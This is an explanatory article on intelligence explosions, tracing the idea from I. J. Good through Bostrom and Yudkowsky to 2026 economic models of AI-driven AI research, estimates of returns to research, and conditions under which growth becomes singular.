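# Intelligence explosions: what could cause a runaway acceleration in AI, and how it could outrun human control

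## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the development of better AI so much that years of progress happen in months or less. It would be driven by a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, the research produces more capable systems, and those systems help more. Such loops are common in technology, and AI has had them for years, but people disagree about how strong this one is or could become. A weak loop would speed up progress for a while and then fade, whereas a strong one could keep accelerating and take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence before anyone had much time to respond. Superintelligence here means AI that is more capable than large organisations of people at nearly all intellectual work.

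### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its name in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes up only a few lines, and it comes apart into four premises:

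1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People designed the machine, so a better designer than people can design a machine better than it.
4. The improved machine can repeat the step, and so can each of its successors.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good only implied the third premise, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated it explicitly in *The Singularity* and also examined what the fourth premise assumes.

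The problem is in the fourth premise. Even if every machine can design a successor somewhat better than itself, the improvements may shrink so quickly that the successors never get very far. Chalmers called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence reaches about 117 times its starting level after fifty generations. But if the first gain is 10% and the gain halves with each generation, intelligence levels off about 21% above the start, however many generations follow. Good gave no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones.

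The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because a more intelligent system might not be better at designing AI. Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity, in which case "10% more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Chalmers answered them by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". It then requires only an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and others that people care about. This keeps the logic intact, but each correlation becomes a separate factual question. An explosion in programming ability might also improve scientific reasoning but leave wisdom roughly unchanged.

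### How the idea developed

Others had similar ideas before Good. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that automata below a "critical size" of complication build only simpler automata, while above that size the process "can become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, 2026). Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good had described an intelligence explosion by 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

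The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wide audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), under the name "singularity". He used the term for the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress and creates still greater intelligence "on a still-shorter time scale". He expected it between 2005 and 2030, and thought it could come through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind. He also described how it might not happen, if hardware progress levelled off because nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. Good had written that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Vinge was gloomier about control, and replied that such a machine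 would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shifted attention from the first highly intelligent machine to the loop of self-improvement. In 2001 he proposed a "seed AI", a system that would improve its own capacity to improve, as well as its performance at particular tasks. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur as an open problem about returns on investment, which depends on how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

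Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms and so release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. In the first self-sustaining pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes; in a bomb k may be around 2.3. Yudkowsky described three similar futures for AI. In a "fizzle", the easy discoveries run out and huge additional effort achieves almost nothing. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", an AI system rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware so quickly that each gain soon leads to a larger one. Yudkowsky warned against reading the illustration as an argument by analogy. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated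 beforehand that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but in 2013 nobody could make a similar calculation for a mind.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. If researchers supply 10 units of effort a year and each point of capability takes 5 units, capability rises by 2 points a year. If AI systems then add 30 units a year and a point still takes 5, capability rises by 8 points a year. But if the easy ideas have run out by then and a point takes 20 units, capability still rises by only 2 points a year, despite four times the effort.

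Bostrom expected the effort put into improving an AI to grow faster than recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. After a point he called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so it grows as the system becomes more capable. Recalcitrance might meanwhile stay low, because a project could buy more hardware or let its AI read the whole internet. One of Bostrom's sample curves reaches infinity after 18 months. However, as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, he offered the equations "for illustration only" and noted that constant recalcitrance could not last.

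The argument is weakest on how near the crossover is. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the chapter, illustrates the difficulty with Google. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback loop is real but negligible. A commenter on the guide added that an AI system would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so the easy gain from doing so would already be used up. Reading on that scale later became the first large step in making a modern language model.

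### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developing one starts with ideas, such as a change to the design of the neural network, a new source of data or a better training procedure. Researchers test these ideas mostly on small models, because full-size tests would cost too much. The next stage is pretraining, a single very large run that can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The network, which consists of adjustable numbers, repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training program changes the numbers slightly after each error. Post-training then turns this predictor into a useful assistant or agent by training it to imitate good examples and rewarding answers that people, other models or automatic tests rate highly. After safety tests, the company deploys the model, running copies of it for customers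 and for its own staff, who use them to work on the next model.

AI can help at each of these stages, though unevenly. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. Claude writes and reviews code, and it matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments. People are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. During large training runs, AI can find faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the cause to one obscure setting in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. AI can also reduce the computation needed for training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), lists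 early cases, including a 2016 system that found better training procedures and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. In post-training, models already write and grade some of the material they learn from.

Labour is only one input to AI progress, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) also counts data and three uses of computing power: experiments, the training run, and running AI systems that do research. AI systems can stand in for human researchers and generate some kinds of data, but this does not create more chips, so a laboratory with a million AI programmers may still have to queue its experiments.

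### Four things that often share a name

AI assistance, full automation, self-sustaining acceleration and growth to infinity are different things, and treating them as one event causes much confusion. An imaginary laboratory helps to separate them. Its staff, working without AI, double algorithmic efficiency every 12 months, so each year a given level of capability takes half as much computation as the year before.

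If AI assistance cuts the time for each doubling from 12 months to 6, progress is twice as fast, but there is no runaway because the doubling time stays constant. This kind of assistance is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

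Full automation means that AI systems do all of the research. Diminishing returns or a bottleneck can still prevent an intelligence explosion. For example, successive doublings in an automated laboratory might take 6, 7 and then 9 months because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, who treated full automation as the decisive moment. They also distinguish the ability to automate research from actual automation, since a company might keep its human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

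Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Suppose the laboratory's doublings now take 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, so that each takes 6 months divided by its number in the sequence. The sixth to tenth doublings, which would have taken five years at the old human pace, then take less than four months in total. This can happen without full automation, because the pace can rise while a fixed human staff still does part of the work. The acceleration may also be short, since a bottleneck can end it.

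Even this laboratory never reaches infinity, because the sum of its doubling times grows without limit. Reaching infinity would require doubling times of something like 6 months, then 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into a single year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Researchers use such curves to model a period of very rapid growth, and assume that something will interrupt the real process before the date when the curve reaches infinity.

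Definitions from 2026 fall at different points along this range. In May, Anthropic reported early signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented that process as recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, meanwhile, saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", according to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two companies comes from their different definitions.

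Researchers don't use the terms uniformly either. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops that fizzle out. Zhang and colleagues require that a system improve its capacity to improve, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly done so in the strong sense. Cunningham and colleagues find the term so inconsistently used that they base their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration instead. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Ord's "explosive growth" includes curves that never do. The broader usage is more helpful for judging danger, because five years of progress in four months would strain any system of oversight, regardless of what happened afterwards.

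The question became practical in 2026 because leading companies began handing real parts of this work to AI. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led about a quarter of its model research and development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Several heads of AI companies joined a call to slow down.

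An intelligence explosion could happen in several ways. The shortest feedback loop is in software, because AI systems can improve training methods without waiting for new machines. A longer loop also includes chips, the factories that make them and the investment that pays for both. More speculative proposals would switch the hardware to neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of nerve cells, or to living nerve cells grown on electrodes. An explosion might also be possible without any individual system improving very much, if large numbers of AI systems working together can do research that none of them could do alone.

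## When does AI research by AI speed itself up?

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the algorithms again. But the work gets harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation that combines effects like these to describe economic growth from research. Much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about which numbers to put into that equation.

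### The Jones equation applied to AI

For AI, the equation is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of increase, L is research labour, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises the pace by only about 52%, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

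The exponent β (beta) expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of c × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29%, so the next doubling takes about 41% longer. A human laboratory can therefore keep up a steady pace only by hiring enough people for L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort, and this ratio is called the returns to research.

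Suppose now that AI systems do all the research. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden model this case in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by holding computing power fixed and making research labour proportional to the level of software. The reasoning is that if an AI researcher needs half as much computation to run, the same chips can run twice as many. So L becomes K × A, where K is the fixed computing power, and the equation becomes

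dA/dt = c × (K × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Efficiency now appears on the right with the exponent 1 + λ − β. Dividing by A again gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Equivalently, the exponent 1 + λ − β must exceed 1, or the returns to research, λ/β, must exceed 1. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so progress accelerates if doubling the research effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency.

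The table shows three cases, all with λ = 0.6, fixed computing power and a first doubling that takes 6 months. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, and they would take 60 months at a constant pace.

| β | Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the one before | First ten doublings | All doublings added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | about 11% longer | 100 months | no limit |
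| 0.5 | 1.2 | about 7% shorter | 45 months | about 7.5 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | about 19% shorter | 28 months | about 32 months |

A laboratory with returns of 0.8 slows down while one with returns of 1.2 speeds up, but the difference would be hard to see at first. After three doublings, the slower laboratory is only about three months behind. The finite totals in the last column mean that the equation gives singular growth, with efficiency reaching infinity at a fixed date, because it assumes that every gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce at once. Ord points out that singular growth is impossible unless the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop, falls rapidly towards zero.

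The returns to research determine whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. λ is poorly known, and the value of 0.6 is only an illustration. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, reports that a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. If returns are 1.2 in both cases, each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last with a λ of 1.4, compared with 7% less with a λ of 0.6.

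Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely, but they don't rule one out. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later summary of the debate. If so, β is above 0, but the loop fades only if β is above λ.

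### Estimates of returns to research

It is difficult to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio, the returns to research, can be estimated from history. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A field whose efficiency doubles every year while its research effort doubles every two years has returns of 2.

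Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, collects the published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The earliest comes from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who studied computer chess in 2024. A year later, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating after AI systems took over the research. They compared the rate of recent software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. Davidson and Houlden made an estimate from computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for computer vision and language models. Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, uses the efficiency of both training and running AI models.

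| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

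Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration. But four of the six ranges extend well below 1, and the central value of the chess estimate, the oldest, is also below 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models supports acceleration most strongly and concerns the most relevant technology, but the low end of its range is only just above 1.

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computation needed to pretrain a model to a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A 2026 estimate by Ho, which covers the whole development process, puts the efficiency gain at ten times a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that pretraining efficiency improves by only 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the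 largest. If research effort triples every year, these figures alone imply returns from about 0.4 to 2.1.

The measure of research effort is also unreliable. Counting researchers leaves out the experimental compute that laboratories were adding during the same years, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from the added compute. This would matter a great deal in a loop with a fixed stock of chips, where only the AI workforce would be growing. The estimates also all come from periods in which people did nearly all the research. They may not predict the progress of an AI workforce that thinks differently, because it could find different ideas easy.

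### Multiplying the links around the loop

Returns above 1 predict acceleration only once AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues built their model to test whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate while people still do much of the work. They represent AI development as a network of linked quantities. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

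To get the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities of the links around it. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by 0.6%. With returns to research of 1, this loop has a strength of 0.6 and fades. The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

returns to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

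The equation for fully automated research is a special case in which doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and only the returns to research remain. While people still do much of the work, doubling efficiency less than doubles research effort, so the returns to research have to be correspondingly higher for AI research to speed itself up.

To put numbers on the condition, the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. It estimates the returns to research by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is estimated to triple each year, with growth in research effort, which also roughly triples. The effort figure is based on staff numbers at the leading laboratories, which have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and on the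 stock of AI chips, which has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The estimated return is exactly 1 only because both growth rates were rounded to the same number.

The link from efficiency to capability is better measured. Across many models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, because both double effective compute. Gundlach's results cast some doubt on this, because if many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, better algorithms without more compute would add fewer points.

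The paper finds almost no direct evidence for the last quantity, the research effort gained per unit of capability. It instead calculates the threshold above which AI research would speed itself up, which is about 15% more research effort per ECI point. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at 15% each roughly doubles research effort. With returns of 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

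For the observed figure, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points lower and came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all, but by April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, and the loop has somewhat more than half the strength it needs.

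The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The engineers gave that figure for Claude Mythos Preview, but the points were counted using a different model. The engineers were also judging their own work. And an engineer who writes code four times as fast but still waits just as long for chips does not do four times as much research.

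But the authors think the value of each point is rising, which an average over 16 points hides. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The condition depends on the value of the next point. If the early points added almost nothing and the recent ones produced most of the fourfold gain, the loop could be near the threshold even though the average is well short of it.

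The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, with the same growth in effort, the returns to research are about 2.1 and each point needs to add only about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Both values are in the literature the paper reviews, so its finding that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on the choice between them. Two of the co-authors called an earlier version of the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

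Even if the condition holds, the acceleration might not extend to all of AI's capabilities. The loop requires only the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think these are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy, because software and mathematics are easy to check automatically. A laboratory's models might then become superb at optimising code while making little progress in messier work. The strengths of the links in the loop can also change as AI improves, so an acceleration may be brief.

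### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), from the same month, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that means each ECI point adds only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort, compared with the 9% they calculated and the 15% they say the loop needs.

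The gap between Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and Naam's is smaller than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues used about the most generous report of AI's usefulness they had, to show that even a fourfold gain would fall short. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a gain of about 2% to 4% per point, which makes the loop roughly 3.5 to 7 times too weak and removes most of the difference from Naam's figure.

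Naam uses OpenAI's records of its own research, which suggest a smaller benefit from AI than Anthropic's engineers reported from their impressions. Without human help, OpenAI's models were about 80% reliable on tasks that would take a person up to about 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview was equally reliable on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's use of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) had grown to 124 times its earlier level per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6 times. If the 16-point rise in the index had brought a 1.6-fold gain instead of a fourfold one, the loop would be about five times too weak.

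Another method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper can produce Naam's range. It treats AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by their quality. Older comparisons of larger models with longer running times imply that one extra ECI point adds about as much as running 15% to 35% more copies. To estimate the effect on research as a whole, the method multiplies this gain by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, assuming that a company spends money where it does most good. If the share is 10%, the loop is about 5 to 10 times too weak to reach the threshold. The share would have to be at least half, and on the 15% estimate AI labour would have to take up nearly the whole budget.

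No laboratory has published that share. OpenAI came closest when it reported that the fraction of its research compute spent on running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. It did not give the starting level, so the fraction could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would support Naam, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would suggest that the loop was already close to sustaining itself.

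The number of experiments per researcher is a better measure than opinions about productivity, because it counts something that happened. But it may have risen slowly because there weren't enough chips to run more experiments, and it doesn't measure whether the experiments were better chosen. Naam calls the calibration tentative and expects AI research to become autonomous eventually, but he doubts that this would produce runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

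Both calculations also describe the loop at a single point in time, and it is changing quickly. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%. That is hard to reconcile with a loop as weak as Naam's lower figure suggests. But it does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was still adding chips, and the condition is about what would happen if it stopped adding them.

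### Doing research more cheaply and doing harder research

The Jones equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If research labour is a single quantity, there must be some number of first-year computer science students who together would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a mediocre AI model could replace an excellent one.

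Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A new AI system that can debug a training run no earlier system could handle raises capability, while one that does familiar debugging with half the computing power raises efficiency. Doing the familiar debugging better also raises efficiency, because Tadepalli's model treats quality and quantity as substitutes within a task.

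Efficiency alone cannot sustain an acceleration. Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks and costs nothing to run. The staff can then concentrate on the other half, but total research output is at most about six times what they could produce alone, under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how far extra work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the slowest essential part of a process comes to determine the pace of the whole.

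Greater capability alone cannot keep AI research accelerating either. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI labour equal to another 400. If AI learns to do more of the tasks but needs just as much computing power to run, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Output can never exceed that of 500 researchers, and as ideas get harder to find, this fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress. Efficiency gains add new AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones.

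A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour from the same chips doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is like the familiar returns to research, but measures savings in the compute needed to run AI rather than to train it. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. In this model, unlike in the simple equation, progress can keep accelerating without AI ever doing all the research, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

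Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by pooling four measures of how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The most relevant measure tracks the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It implies that running a model of a given ability becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Across all four measures, efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year while research staff grows about 2.4 times, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

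The capability return depends on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work AI could not previously do. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, well above the threshold.

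Both conditions hold in this baseline, but lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent the acceleration. To see how much the result depends on uncertain inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Capability passed its threshold in 85% of them, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli does not regard the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The ranges represent scattered published estimates, and the model leaves out experimental compute, which could stop the loop even with both returns above 1.

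Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so its condition is usually the harder of the two to meet. This result is firmer because it does not depend on exactly where the threshold lies. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

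But the capability estimate may be less reliable than its margin suggests. It implies that, with compute growing as it has, AI takes over more than 90% of the remaining human-only research each year. The estimate is based on tidy test tasks whose results a computer can check, and OpenAI's records of real research don't show the same progress. At the benchmark's rate of growth, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle reliably should have roughly tripled between January and July 2026. Naam reports that it was about 15 minutes for the period as a whole and much the same in July. OpenAI's researchers may have been giving their models messier tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. If they were not, capability could be the tighter constraint after all.

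## Could growth become infinitely fast, or only faster and faster?

In the Jones equation, efficiency reaches infinity at a fixed date when returns to research are above 1. Ord argues that this result depends heavily on the form of the equation. Progress can keep speeding up forever without reaching infinity. When a model includes the time each round of improvement takes, a strong feedback loop normally leads to this kind of growth.

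### Why the usual equation leaves no middle ground

Most models of the loop make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of the current level: dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability or efficiency and k sets the scale. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Times that shrink by a constant percentage have a finite sum, so if the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years. The same happens for any r above 1, so in this family of equations all super-exponential growth becomes infinite in a finite time.

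Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = kA log A. The percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit, so growth is still super-exponential. But log A rises by only a fixed amount each time A doubles, so if the first doubling takes one unit of time, the next ones take roughly 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times has no limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four fractions, the next eight, and so on. A therefore never reaches infinity. The imaginary laboratory whose doublings took 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 followed this pattern.

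A general test for singular growth is to add up the time each small gain takes, all the way to infinity, and see whether the total is finite. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari had already applied this test to AI in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), but they are more optimistic than Ord about using it in practice. They propose that companies track the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. They argue that growth cannot run away if this figure stays at or below 1%.

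For A log A, that figure is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 at every level even though growth never reaches a singularity. A low figure doesn't exclude a singularity either, since the figure could rise later. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the condition depends on the whole curve. He still counts them as limited evidence.

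A growth rate of A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But growth could easily be slower than this if researchers duplicated work or new ideas became harder to find. Ord says he would treat the case as little more than a footnote if AI improved continuously.

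### Counting turns of the loop

The continuous equations assume that every gain speeds up research immediately. In reality, a company has to develop an improvement and put it to use before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this delay to the one in feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI each step can last months or years.

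Suppose each turn of the loop takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million after four years. Under the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after six months. With yearly steps it never does, whatever rule sets their size, because only finitely many steps come before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

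Shorter and shorter turns can. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times, or lengths of the turns, add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up without limit.

Suppose the generation times add up to four years. The loop then turns infinitely many times within four years, and because the gains add up without limit, A passes every finite level in that time. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, however often the loop turns.

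Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If a loop's turns take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A, then A grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity. If the nth turn instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, then A does reach infinity, after about 100 years. Even this growth is slow for most of that time, and after 50 years A has gained only about 70 units.

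The theorem is about generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a loop always takes a year but multiplies A by 2, then 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. It keeps falling towards zero, but each year still contains a finite number of doublings. A rising growth rate also doesn't show that growth will become infinite at some date. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would remain finite at every later date.

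### Chips that design faster chips

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each generation arrives sooner than the last in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In the simplest version, computer speeds double every two years, and AI systems then take over designing the computers. When the chips become twice as fast, so do the AI designers running on them, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite.

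If nobody can design, make and install a new generation of chips in less than three months, the first four doublings are unchanged and end after 45 months, with chips 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, every doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential and speed increases 16-fold each year. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, the chips are 32 times their starting speed. After eight years, they are about two million times their starting speed. If the minimum were one month, speed would eventually grow about 4,000-fold a year.

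The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a speed-up slower than exponential can still produce a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years to produce its successor, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit.

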